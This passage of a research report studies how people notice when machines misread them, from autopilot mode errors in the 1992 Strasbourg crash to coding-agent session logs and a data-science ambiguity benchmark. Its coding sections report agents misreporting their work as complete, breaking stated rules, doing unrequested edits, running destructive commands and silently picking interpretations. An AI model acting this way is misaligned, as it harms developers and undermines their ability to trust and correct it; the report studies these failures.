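where *d* measures how far apart two courses of action are. The person and the robot exchange missing facts until both distances are small. An exchange starts when the person interrupts, or when the person does something the robot did not expect. In the second case, the robot describes what it expected and what it saw, and asks the person to explain. At the end, the person restates what the robot has told them, so that a misunderstanding of the correction itself can come out. Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment in which people and a robot host a dinner party together, but they report no results.

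*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-way system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. It starts when the user asks why the robot can't do something, such as pick up the greenish cup. A language model then checks whether the robot knows this kind of object, can already do the action, and has located the object, and whether some condition is blocking the action. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system corrects the robot's record.

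Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each, using the small open model Mistral Small 3.2. The system correctly explained every failure to locate an object, but only 79% of the cases where an unmet condition blocked the action. Some errors came from obscure names in the robot's database, such as `ikea_bagganas` for a kitchen cabinet. With a dictionary of these names, accuracy on the blocked actions rose to 92%. The researchers have not yet run a user study.

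The system deals with disagreements about objects and what the robot can do with them, and checking the kitchen would settle many of these. Besch and colleagues leave mismatched goals to future work. The user also has to notice a problem before the system can explain it, and is less likely to notice one when the robot is competently carrying out the wrong task.

### When an agent's answers and actions differ

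Asking agents about their mental models may not reveal a misunderstanding, because an agent's answers need not match the interpretation it acts on. The agent on the meme page said yes to pagination and then built infinite scroll. A language model could rate ten pairs of concepts exactly as the operator would and still base its next edit on a different interpretation of the task.

Poelitz and colleagues raise a similar doubt about conversation, since a model can pick up its partner's words because of patterns in language, without sharing a plan. In one session, after the model placed a striped piece, the person told it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. On the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the correction.

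In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) separate a person's mental model from the representations a machine maintains, and both from whether the person and machine act compatibly. When they write that an agent "understands" something, they are referring to its representations and actions, and make no claim about human-like comprehension. An operator can likewise treat an agent's answer as a prediction of what it will do. If the agent says it will build numbered pages, its first edit to the page controls should contain page numbers.

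If the agent describes the wrong task, the operator can correct it immediately. A correct description gives only some reassurance, so the operator still needs to look at the agent's first actions.

It is also possible to detect from team members' actions alone, without asking them questions, that they have different models of their task. Seo and colleagues (2021), cited by Lindley and colleagues, did this for a simulated healthcare team using Bayesian inference. The method needs a specified model of the task and of how each teammate behaves. A hospital procedure can provide much of that information in advance, but a two-line request to a coding agent can't.

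## Mode errors on the flight deck

An autopilot can interpret a pilot's input in only a few ways, and its designers know all of them. Even so, crews have flown for a minute or more toward a result they did not intend while their instruments showed the evidence. These cases show how well signs of a misunderstanding help people notice it when all the possible interpretations are known.

### How one input can mean two things

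A *mode* is a setting that determines what a machine does with an input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote. Someone presses the power button to turn on the DVD player, but the remote is in TV mode, so the television turns off. The remote works properly, and the person pressed the button they meant to.

This is a *mode error*, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, attributes such errors to the person and the machine together, because the person has to lose track of the mode and the machine has to treat the same input differently depending on the mode. Some people, including pilots, have gone back to a separate remote for each device, which removes the second condition.

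### The descent toward Strasbourg

On the evening of January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while descending toward Strasbourg in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) presents the investigating commission's findings.

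The crew had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The A320's autopilot offered two modes for this. In flight path angle mode the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and the same window, which showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "33".

An angle corresponds to a different rate at each speed:

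vertical speed = ground speed × tan(angle)

The commission's figure for a normal approach was roughly 800 feet per minute, which gives an angle of 3.3 degrees at 137 knots over the ground (one knot is about 101 feet per minute). The aircraft was flying faster, at about 170 knots, and would have needed to descend at about 1,000 feet per minute to hold that angle. Instead it descended at 3,300 feet per minute, 2,500 more than the normal rate, on a path of about 11 degrees.

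The commission could not establish the cause, but it rated two explanations as "quite probable". In the first, the captain thought the autopilot was in angle mode. A single button switched between two pairs of settings: compass heading with vertical speed, and ground track with flight path angle. The captain had been using the heading setting to follow the controller's instructions, and may have forgotten to switch before descending, or may have pressed an identical button nearby that changed the altitude display to meters. In the second explanation, the captain knew he was in vertical speed mode but mechanically dialed in the number from his briefing about four and a half minutes earlier.

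Only the first of these is a mode error, although both put "33" in the window. The commission also considered a fault in the autopilot's control panel, which it called "very improbable" in its conclusions. *Airbus A320-111*, a later account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the mode mix-up as "highly probable", a stronger claim than the commission made.

No recorder had stored the autopilot's mode, so the investigators inferred it from the aircraft's movements, much as an observer infers a goal from actions. They simulated the flight in each mode and compared the results with the recorded data. In angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent rate of no more than about 3,050 feet per minute. As the simulated autopilot neared its target, it started to ease off at a descent rate of about 1,965 feet per minute in angle mode and about 2,250 in vertical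 speed mode. The recorded data matched the figure for vertical speed mode.

The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission concluded that the mode was "almost certainly" vertical speed. For an agent, this would be called the committed reading. The conclusion does not explain how the captain came to select that mode, because the aircraft would have flown the same way under either of the two probable explanations.

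### What the crew could have seen

The descent lasted just under a minute. The autopilot, in vertical speed mode, began it with the same push it would have used for any target from 1,050 to 6,000 feet per minute. The target affected only how long the push lasted, so the first seconds looked much like the start of a normal descent. A normal descent would have settled at a steady rate after about a dozen seconds, but this one passed 1,000 feet per minute after 15 seconds and kept getting steeper.

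The aircraft's rate of descent was an earlier sign of the problem than its altitude. Extending the flaps had made the aircraft climb slightly just as the descent began, and it took 26 seconds to drop below the correct path. Until then, a pilot who compared the altitude with the chart would not have found the aircraft too low.

| Instrument | What it showed | Why the crew could miss the error |
|---|---|---|
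| Window on the control panel | "33", with the mode in small letters | The digits were three times the size of the letters |
| Mode line on the main flight display | The active mode, with a box around it for ten seconds after a change | A pilot could read it only by looking almost straight at it |
| Flight director (guidance symbols on the same display) | Centered bars, meaning that the aircraft was on course | It compared the flight path with the autopilot's target, not with the crew's plan |
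| Vertical speed scale | A needle at its 2,000-foot limit and two digits, in amber from about 20 seconds into the descent | The needle could not show how far past the limit the rate was |
| Altimeter | A rapidly falling altitude | The crew had to compare it with the chart |
| Navigation display | The aircraft's horizontal position | It had no picture of the vertical path |

The flight director is the most troubling of these instruments because it gave the crew a reason to feel confident. Its bars were correctly centered, since the aircraft was accurately following the target it had been given. Airbus's general rule was that pilots should set a value on the control panel and then check it on the main flight display, but that display did not show the selected vertical speed or flight path angle.

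The steep descent made the aircraft fly too fast. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed the speed and extended the airbrakes. He didn't look into the cause, although the amber vertical speed reading was on the same display. The commission thought this was probably because he was almost totally confident that the autopilot was doing what he believed he had asked. About 12 seconds later he remarked that they would have to watch that it didn't descend. The co-pilot was reporting their horizontal position at that moment, which probably drew the captain's attention back to it.

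The commission uses the term *warning potential* for how well information can alert someone who is attending to something else or misunderstands the situation. In its view, the displays worked for a crew who already knew their flight path but could not adequately warn a crew who were wrong about it. An early sign that looks obvious to an investigator, who knows what to look for, can therefore be of little use to the person who needs it.

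The displays were only part of the problem. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. They left out many of the announcements their airline required, including changes of autopilot mode, and there is no sign that they compared height with distance during the descent. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, though the commission does not conclude that one would have prevented the crash.

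Testing before the aircraft entered service had not exposed the problem. In 50 flights and 20 simulator sessions, observers recorded 97 crew errors but found no mode confusion that they could attribute to the flight deck's design. Pilots in training later made mode errors fairly often but usually caught them quickly. From reported incidents, the commission estimated that crews failed to notice one for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours, which is far too rare for 70 test runs to reveal. It warned that such reports understate the true rate.

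Airbus later changed the window. According to the FAA, it now shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", which pilots are unlikely to mistake for an angle. The commission had recommended this kind of change, and had also recommended that the main flight display show the selected value.

### Machines that change mode on their own

The Strasbourg recordings contain no sign that the autopilot switched between angle and vertical speed modes during the final turn and descent. If the captain did make a mode error, it was because the mode stayed the same when he needed it to change. Mode errors can also happen when the autopilot changes mode by itself. On this flight, it would have left vertical speed mode to protect the flaps if the aircraft had reached 204 knots with its flaps in that position, but the aircraft only reached about 192 knots.

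On a simple device, the mode changes only when the user changes it, so users can keep track by remembering what they did. An autopilot may also change mode because the aircraft has reached a certain altitude or speed, or because another system has acted. Pilots therefore need *mode awareness*, which means knowing what mode the automation is in and what it will do next as a result. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, called for revising the idea of mode error to account for such automation. Their report includes an early version of their 1995 paper, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

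Pilots who lose mode awareness ask what the automation is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Researchers call these incidents *automation surprises*. The questions are a good sign that the machine is not doing what the crew expected, but pilots ask them only after it has done something that looks wrong, and the crew at Strasbourg never asked them. An operator who is not surprised by an agent's work may have understood it correctly, or may not have looked closely enough.

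Woods adds in the same report that badly adapted technology tends to place new demands on people when they are already busiest. The Air Inter crew most needed to check the mode when they also had to correct their course, set the flaps, lower the landing gear and answer the controller, all within about a minute.

### Looking at an indicator and taking it in

In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested whether pilots miss mode changes because they never look at the indicator. Twenty experienced airline pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers included difficult events involving the automation, tracked the pilots' eye movements, and assessed how well the pilots understood the system.

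The pilots looked at basic flight information such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode indications. They often did not check that a mode they had selected by hand was active, and they often missed mode changes that the automation made by itself. Even when they looked at the mode indication, they sometimes did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behavior. Sarter and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of complex modes and partly to displays that showed too little about what the automation was doing.

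A brighter indicator would help a pilot who hadn't looked at it, but would do much less for one who had read the mode's name correctly and didn't know what the aircraft would do in that mode.

Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite this study as evidence that looking at an indication does not ensure awareness or understanding. They add that people can be aware of information they have not looked at. For example, one pilot may learn of a mode change because the other announces it. Eye-tracking data is therefore weak evidence of what a person knew.

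The same distinction applies to the records that AI agents leave. A log may show that an agent printed "using vertical speed mode", or its equivalent, while the operator had the window open. To catch a mismatch, the operator also has to read the line, understand what it implies for the result, and compare that with what they wanted. An operator who [approves an agent's plan](#) has to take the same steps.

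### Repeating a clearance

Pilots and controllers routinely check for misunderstandings before the pilot acts on an instruction. The controller issues a *clearance*, which is permission to do something such as descend to a given altitude. The pilot repeats it, which is called the *readback*, and the controller listens for mistakes. If the controller says 5,000 feet and the pilot repeats 3,000, the controller can correct the error in a few seconds.

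The reliability of readback depends on how often pilots repeat a clearance wrongly and how often controllers miss the error. In an invented example, pilots make an error in 1 readback out of 100 and controllers miss 1 error out of 5, so 1 clearance in 500 goes ahead with an uncorrected error. But neither rate includes clearances that the pilot repeats correctly but understands differently from the controller.

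The Air Inter flight received such a clearance about 27 minutes before the crash, when a controller told the crew to fly via Luxeuil for a standard arrival at Strasbourg. The co-pilot read this back. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism, two standard routes matched the instruction. The readback showed that the co-pilot had heard the instruction, but it was just as ambiguous.

The next difference, over how the plane would approach the airport, was more consequential. The Strasbourg controller expected the crew to fly straight in to runway 05. The crew planned to approach runway 23 from the other side, where radio beams would guide them down, and then circle around to land on 05. When they first made contact, the controller cleared them to a point called ANDLO at 5,000 feet but did not name a runway or a type of approach, and the crew did not ask. About two and a half minutes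 later, the controller cleared them for an approach to runway 05 in words that could mean either flying straight in or flying a longer procedure with an extra loop. The crew explained their plan about 47 seconds after that.

The aircraft's altitude was already a sign of the difference. To follow the clearance strictly, the aircraft had to be at 5,000 feet when it passed ANDLO, which would also have suited a straight-in approach. It passed at 9,480 feet, and the crew had made no attempt to descend faster, which was much more likely if they were planning to fly on toward the other runway. The controller later said that the altitude had been readable on the radar screen throughout. Someone watching it could have noticed the difference about a minute before the crew said what they were doing, but only if they were considering both plans.

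By the time the plans became clear, the aircraft was too high and too fast to fly straight in. The controller warned of a delay for runway 23, the crew switched to runway 05, and the controller offered to guide them back around to ANDLO. That guidance did not line them up properly, which added to the rush before the final descent. The commission lists the ambiguous communication as one of the factors in the accident.

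A readback in different words would have been more informative than repeating the clearance. If the co-pilot had answered the first Strasbourg clearance with "descending to 5,000 feet, then continuing for runway 23", the controller would have heard the difference at once. An agent that only repeats a request, as in "I'll paginate the page", also leaves it ambiguous.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

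The flight director has a close counterpart in coding. An agent that misreads a request often writes tests for its own work, and those tests check the code against the same misreading. If the developer wanted page numbers and the agent built infinite scroll, the code can still pass every test. The results are accurate, but they don't show the developer that the agent built the wrong feature.

The comparison with AI agents is weaker when it comes to listing the possible misunderstandings. Modern flight guidance systems typically have more than 20 modes, which is a lot for a pilot to keep in mind but few enough for an engineer to list in full. Engineers can name and display each mode and train pilots to recognize it. Nobody can list all the ways to interpret an open-ended request, so nobody can build a similar indicator for it.

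An aircraft's mode indicator also shows the autopilot's actual state, apart from rare faults. An agent's description of its plan is less dependable, because the agent may not follow it in its next action. The autopilot also behaves more consistently. The investigators could tell two modes apart by a difference of under 300 feet per minute in the point at which the autopilot eased off, whereas language-model agents can vary between runs even when they interpret the task the same way.

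The source of the error also differs. In vertical speed mode, "33" has exactly one meaning, and the autopilot carried it out; the captain was wrong about what the machine would do. An operator who gives an agent an underspecified instruction may understand how the agent works and still get the wrong result. Training operators to understand their tools better is a sensible remedy for mode errors, but it would only partly address this problem.

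Agents do have some advantages over the A320's autopilot. A language model can ask about a request if it notices that the request is odd or incomplete, whereas the autopilot couldn't ask whether the captain really wanted to descend at four times the normal rate. An operator can also stop most agents halfway through a task to think, but a crew descending toward a mountain can't stop the plane.

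## Misread requests in 20,574 real coding sessions

Developers can stop or correct a coding agent at any point, and some publish the logs. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Their study is also the source of the meme page and most of the other coding examples so far. One set of logs came from public projects, where developers had added chats they exported with a tool called SpecStory. The other came from an earlier release of the dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues present in *SWE-chat* (2026), whose contributors had agreed to have their sessions logged. Together, the two sets cover agents used in a code editor and agents used from the command line.

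### Finding the episodes

GPT-5.4, a language model, analyzed the 20,574 sessions in three passes. In the first, it looked for episodes in which the agent had failed to do what the developer said or to work out what the developer meant. Each episode had to include a quotation from the log and an objection or correction from the developer. In the second pass, the model was given only the description and quotations, and it removed any claim the quotations did not support. In the third, it labeled each remaining episode by its form, cause, consequences and how it ended. This left 16,118 episodes.

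The second pass was strict, keeping 56% of the candidates in one test. When Tang and colleagues removed its list of reasons for rejecting an episode, it kept 74%, but 27 of the 30 extra episodes they read were false alarms. In their checks against human judgment, 93% of the retained episodes were real and 82% of the labels were right. On a separate set of 500 sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 episodes and GPT-5.4 found 340.

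The labels for cause are the least reliable. When GPT-5.4 gave each label in a separate prompt, its cause label matched its earlier one in only 61% of episodes. The two human labelers agreed with each other about as rarely.

### How often agents misread a request

| Form of failure | Share of episodes | Example from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated rule | about 38% | Changing a login system again after the developer said this had destroyed user data |
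| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Building infinite scroll for "paginate" |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | about 23% | Confirming that a task was complete when a database column was missing |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | Writing a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | Blaming old hosting settings for errors in current files |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changing a slide's format when asked why it was landscape |
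| Errors in running commands | 2.87% | Using Bash syntax in PowerShell |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 30% of the episodes have more than one form.

About 4,340 episodes were misread requests. Tang and colleagues trace 44.10% of these to an underspecified instruction, or roughly 1,900 episodes (12% of all episodes). A clarifying question had the best chance of helping in these cases. Across all episodes, the most common cause was failure to follow a clear instruction (36.49%), and the log did not show the cause for another 26.85%.

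The label "underspecified" is looser here than in *Ambig-DS*, because GPT-5.4 worked from descriptions and quotations and could not check whether the project's files would have settled what the developer meant. In some of the 1,900 episodes, the agent may therefore have been able to find the answer by reading more files, without asking the developer.

Episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, broken rules and inaccurate reports grew as a share of episodes. The share of misread requests showed no significant trend in either editor sessions or command-line sessions.

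Episodes also tend to recur from one session to the next. After a session with at least one episode of any form, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Part of this may be because some projects are harder or some developers complain more readily. Either way, an operator who has just had to correct an agent has some reason to watch the start of the next task more closely.

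### When the agent does more than anyone asked

Misread requests tend to turn up in the same sessions as work that goes beyond the request. Tang and colleagues measure this with *lift*, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

In the logs, misread requests and unrequested work occurred in the same session 1.39 times as often as they would if the two were unrelated, the highest lift for any pair of failures. For example, if agents misread a request in 30 of 100 sessions and did unrequested work in 20, about 6 sessions would contain both by chance. A lift of 1.39 would raise that to about 8.

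The link also appears within single episodes. Of the episodes in which the agent did unrequested work, 39.29% also involved a misread request, compared with 26.95% of all episodes. Only about 15% of misread requests came with unrequested work, so as a sign of misreading, unrequested work has a precision of 39% and a recall of 15%. Precision would probably be lower in live monitoring, because these figures leave out extra work that no developer complained about. The two labels also overlap somewhat. For example, the agent that reformatted the slides received both for a single edit.

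Tang and colleagues repeatedly saw agents make edits like that one, taking a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code. In the current version of SWE-chat, developers ask about existing code or behavior in 18.2% of their messages, more often than they ask for new code, so agents have many chances to make this mistake.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether newer models treat questions as instructions. They cut 100 real SWE-chat sessions off partway and had another language model continue each one in the developer's place. In one version of the test, every new message was a "how" or "why" question, such as why some code was slow, and none asked for a change. A judge model then checked whether the agent had done anything beyond reading. Of the three models tested (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra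 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions at roughly twice the rate of the next highest. An edit that follows a question is one of the easier signs for an operator to use, because noticing it takes no knowledge of the code.

In the other common pattern, the developer asks for something small and the agent adds infrastructure or redesigns what was there. Stating the limits of a request can make a large difference. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu and Zhang, 2026) reports about 7,500 trials on harmless tasks, counting actions outside the scope that the user had authorized. Removing the passage that spelled out this scope raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks. Without that passage, the agent had to infer the limits, and it sometimes inferred wider ones than the task allowed.

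The agents' perfect score when the limits were stated is hard to reconcile with the logs, where developers complained most often that agents broke rules they had been given. Qu and Zhang suspect that an agent told its limits matches its actions to the wording and stops working out the boundaries for itself. Real sessions also run over many turns, and a rule from the first message may have little influence by the fortieth. The software around the model also mattered. Agents in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% in three more permissive products.

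### Editors and the command line

Developers who work with an agent inside an editor tend to give it small pieces of work and look at each result. On the command line, they more often hand over a larger task.

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Developer messages per session (median) | 3 | 5 |
| Episodes per developer message | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Share caused by an underspecified instruction | 17.65% | 11.15% |
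| Share in which the agent broke a stated rule | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Share with faulty code | 22.89% | 8.49% |

The second and third rows together imply roughly two episodes from underspecified instructions per 100 messages in editors, and about half an episode per 100 on the command line. An episode enters the data only when the developer objects, and a developer who looks at every edit has more chances to object, so the difference doesn't show that agents understand command-line users four times as well. Tang and colleagues also warn that the two groups used different agents for different kinds of work.

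Damage was uncommon in both settings. In 90.50% of all episodes the developer lost only time or trust, and in 8.44% the damage was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes did lasting harm, some through destructive commands. When command-line agents caused damage, it more often reached beyond the code they were working on. It affected other parts of the project in 31.03% of these cases, compared with 12.70% in editors, and outside systems such as live websites in 7.82%, compared with 1.60%. An unnoticed mismatch can therefore spread further on the command line, where developers also objected less often per message.

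### Who notices, and when

Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) ended with a visible resolution, because developers report failures more readily than they confirm fixes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pointed it out. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%, or about 45 episodes.

The last figure may make agents look worse than they are. Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which a developer had objected, so they would usually have missed cases where an agent caught its own misreading before the developer spoke. Comparing kinds of failure is more informative. Agents corrected their own errors in running commands in 20.21% of the resolved cases, because the command's output usually showed at once that something was wrong. When an agent builds working infinite scroll instead of page numbers, there is no such output, and only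 the developer knows that the agent misread the request.

The study doesn't estimate how early developers notice a misread request, because none of its four labels records how many turns passed before the developer objected. In both of its detailed examples, the meme page and the slides, the developer responded to the problem in the next message. The longer the agent runs before that message, the more work the developer is too late to prevent. Baumann and colleagues report that half of all turns with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, take about 20 seconds or less and 90% take under a minute and a half, but one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more.

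A developer can catch a misreading before the agent's turn ends by interrupting it. In one SWE-chat session, the developer asked for an update to a README file, the page that introduces a project. The agent started running installation commands in the shell. The developer stopped it and sent the same request again, word for word. An agent is much more likely to install software if it has taken the README as instructions to carry out than if it means to edit the text, so the first command revealed the probable misreading.

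As of September 2026, SWE-chat holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. For the sessions with Claude Code, Baumann and colleagues counted how often each side stepped in:

| What happened | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped to ask for clarification | about 3% |
| The developer interrupted the agent | 4.5% |
| The developer pushed back after the agent had finished | 45.7% |

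Developers thus interrupted the agent more often than it asked them anything, and corrected it afterwards ten times as often as they interrupted.

The 45.7% is far above the 5 episodes per 100 messages that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, even though some of the sessions are the same. Most of the gap comes from what each group counted. Baumann and colleagues count as pushback any report that the code doesn't work and any change of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", neither of which means that the agent misread the request. Their labels are also noisier. The small model that assigned them matched human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, and its prompt favored pushback in uncertain cases with words like "wrong" or "undo". The rate is better understood as a measure of how much developers steer the agent than of how often misunderstandings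 occur.

In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to present a plan, using the command that exits Claude Code's planning mode. That command makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues take this to mean that developers often redirect the agent before it has changed any code. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because this command always comes at the end of planning, where a pause is natural, while most tool calls come in the middle of other work. Still, it suggests that developers who see a plan use it to catch problems.

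### Mismatches that nobody reports

All of these counts include only problems that a developer noticed and wrote about. They miss cases where the developer fixed the code without commenting or never discovered that the agent had misunderstood. SWE-chat may also be missing some of the worst misunderstandings, because when a developer abandons the agent's work altogether, the log usually doesn't reach the public repository.

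The filtering probably removed some real mismatches too. Of the candidates that GPT-5.4 rejected in its second pass, 19.60% were cases where the agent had supposedly misread the developer's intent but the developer had not objected. Tang and colleagues were right to drop them, since a model can't determine from a log what the developer privately wanted.

Users of ordinary chatbots often don't signal that something has gone wrong. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one common type, which Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, the chatbot answers a different goal than the user's, but the answer is plausible enough that neither side remarks on it.

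Most of these users sent only one message, so they had no later turn in which to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, which are more comparable to coding sessions, the invisible share fell to 50%. They also gave 2,000 of the opening messages to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Those models failed much less often, but most of their failures would still have been invisible. Coding differs from chat because developers usually run the code and complain if it is broken. But they may not complain if it runs well and does something slightly different from what they wanted.

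Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating the developer, because they then know what the developer wants. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions with simulated users, has separate labels for a requirement the agent misunderstood and one the user never mentioned, which are often impossible to tell apart in real logs. But a simulated user is limited to the wishes someone wrote down for it, while real developers often work out what they want as they go.

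### Failures as users describe them

Researchers can also look for misread requests in people's complaints, without choosing the categories in advance. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read a sample to build a list of failure types, used a language model to look for types they had missed, and ended up with 23. A classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

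None of the 23 failure types is a misread request. The closest is *planning failure*, in which the agent's plan departs from the task, for example by redefining the task's goal. Planning failures account for 1.8% of the reported failures, work beyond the task's scope for 7.5%, and breaking an explicit instruction for 13.0%.

This doesn't contradict the 26.95% from the session logs. Mittal and colleagues set out to study how agents behave, and told their classifier to report no failure when it was unclear whether the agent was at fault. That can easily be unclear when an agent misreads a vague request. People also describe what they saw, an agent changing files it should have left alone, and may never ask whether it had understood the task differently. A misunderstanding about the limits of a task would then appear among the complaints about scope.

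One of the rarer types, at 0.8%, is the *role boundary violation*, in which the agent acts outside the role or mode it was given. One user wanted only recommendations but found the agent rewriting the document. This is the same mistake as treating a question as an instruction. Mittal and colleagues matched this type to existing research on mode error, such as when a pilot loses track of the autopilot's mode. The match is imperfect, because a user who puts an agent in planning mode and then sees it edit files knows which mode they chose.

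The Reddit percentages are weak evidence of how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read short scenarios for five of the failure types and said whether they had experienced them. The ranking by experience was almost uncorrelated with the Reddit ranking (0.03) and unrelated to what the same people had recalled unprompted at the start of the survey. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated flattery and excessive apology said they had experienced them, but none of the 73 had mentioned them unprompted.

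The participants also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected the more serious types to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Unrequested work leaves traces that a user can check, at least in code. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond a small fix, threw out all of its changes, redid the fix by hand, and now reads the list of changed lines before every commit instead of relying on the agent's summary.

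## Data-science agents that silently choose what to predict

A researcher who reads session logs has to guess what the developer wanted. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser and colleagues avoid this guesswork by taking tasks whose intended reading is known and deleting the words that state it. If an agent then picks one of the possible readings and delivers finished work without mentioning that it had a choice, it has made a *silent commitment*. *ClarEval* lists this as the most common failure of coding agents that have only one turn to respond.

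The tasks come from machine learning benchmarks. The agent gets a training table that includes the answers and a test table that leaves them out. It trains a model on the first, predicts the answers for the second, and submits a file of predictions for a program to score.

### How a clear task gets a second reading

One of the original tasks is to predict the number of bikes rented in each hour. The training table has columns such as temperature and humidity, plus `count`, the total rentals. To make the task ambiguous, the researchers renamed `count` to `val_1`, gave the other columns names like `f_01`, and changed "predicted count" in the prompt to "predicted value". They also added a decoy column, `val_2`. The test table contains neither `val_1` nor `val_2`, so either could be the column to predict.

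The decoy has to be as believable as the real column. To make one, the researchers take columns that are only weakly related to the real answers, combine them into one score per row, and hand out the real answers again in the order of that score. Here is an invented example with four hours:

| Hour | Real rentals | Combined score | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 90 |
| B | 40 | −1.2 | 10 |
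| C | 90 | 1.5 | 200 |
| D | 200 | −0.3 | 40 |

Hour B has the lowest score, so it gets the smallest number, 10. Both columns contain the same four numbers, so their averages and ranges match. The correlation between their rankings is exactly zero. A decoy built this way could still be easier to predict from the other columns, which would make it recognizable, so the researchers add noise until a standard model predicts both about equally well. In 44 of the 51 tasks, the model's scores for the two columns were within 0.10 of each other, on scales where 1 is perfect.

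They then tried to identify the real column using six methods, including statistical rules and language models that reasoned about the subject matter. The methods were right in 49% to 63% of tasks. With only 51 tasks, none of these results clearly differs from guessing, though the best one is also consistent with the data slightly revealing which column is real.

In a second set of 61 tasks, the column to predict is clear, but the prompt no longer includes the scoring rule. For example, one task is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded. The original prompt specifies scoring by *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen successful request gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half. An agent given this rule should submit probabilities. Predicting 0.4 for a request that succeeded and 0.2 for one that failed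 ranks the pair correctly, but rounding both to 0 creates a tie and gets only half credit.

Tasks in both sets had to pass the researchers' checklist for having more than one reading. The edited prompt also had to avoid giving away the intended reading, and the rest of the task had to be intact. The researchers rejected 37 of 149 candidates. The intended reading is only a convention for scoring. An agent that picks `val_2` has not reasoned badly, because nothing it was given favors `val_1`.

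### What the agents chose and what they disclosed

Stoisser and colleagues ran five models on the ambiguous tasks without offering them a way to ask questions. They also had a language model judge what each run disclosed, looking separately at the agent's working notes (its reasoning and code) and at its final answer. These are the results when the target was unclear:

| Model | Pursued a wrong target | Notes stated outright that the target was unclear | Final answer named the choice without inviting correction | Final answer invited correction |
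|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 64% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 42% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 30% | 65% | 4% |

The error rate in the second column averages 50%, which is what an agent would get by tossing a coin. Always choosing `val_1` would do about as well, because the real column has that name in roughly half the tasks. The agents' silence, shown in the last column, reflects worse on them than their error rate. They could have ended with a sentence like "I assumed X; let me know if you wanted Y", but four of the five never did.

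GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the intended column in only 27% and 26% of runs, worse than picking between the two columns at random. One reason may be that agents can also invent a third target. In the bike task, Gemini 3 Flash guessed that `val_1` and `val_2` were the rentals by casual and registered users, which the original data had listed separately, and trained its model on their sum. The guess was sensible but wrong, because `val_1` was already the total. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.692, down from 0.937 on the clear version of the task. An observer who considered only the two columns as possible targets would have missed this interpretation.

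Runs that predicted a wrong column scored far lower, but their files looked normal and the scoring program accepted them. On a scale where 1 matches the best known result, runs on the intended column averaged 0.70 to 0.85, depending on the model, and runs on a wrong one averaged 0.13 to 0.17.

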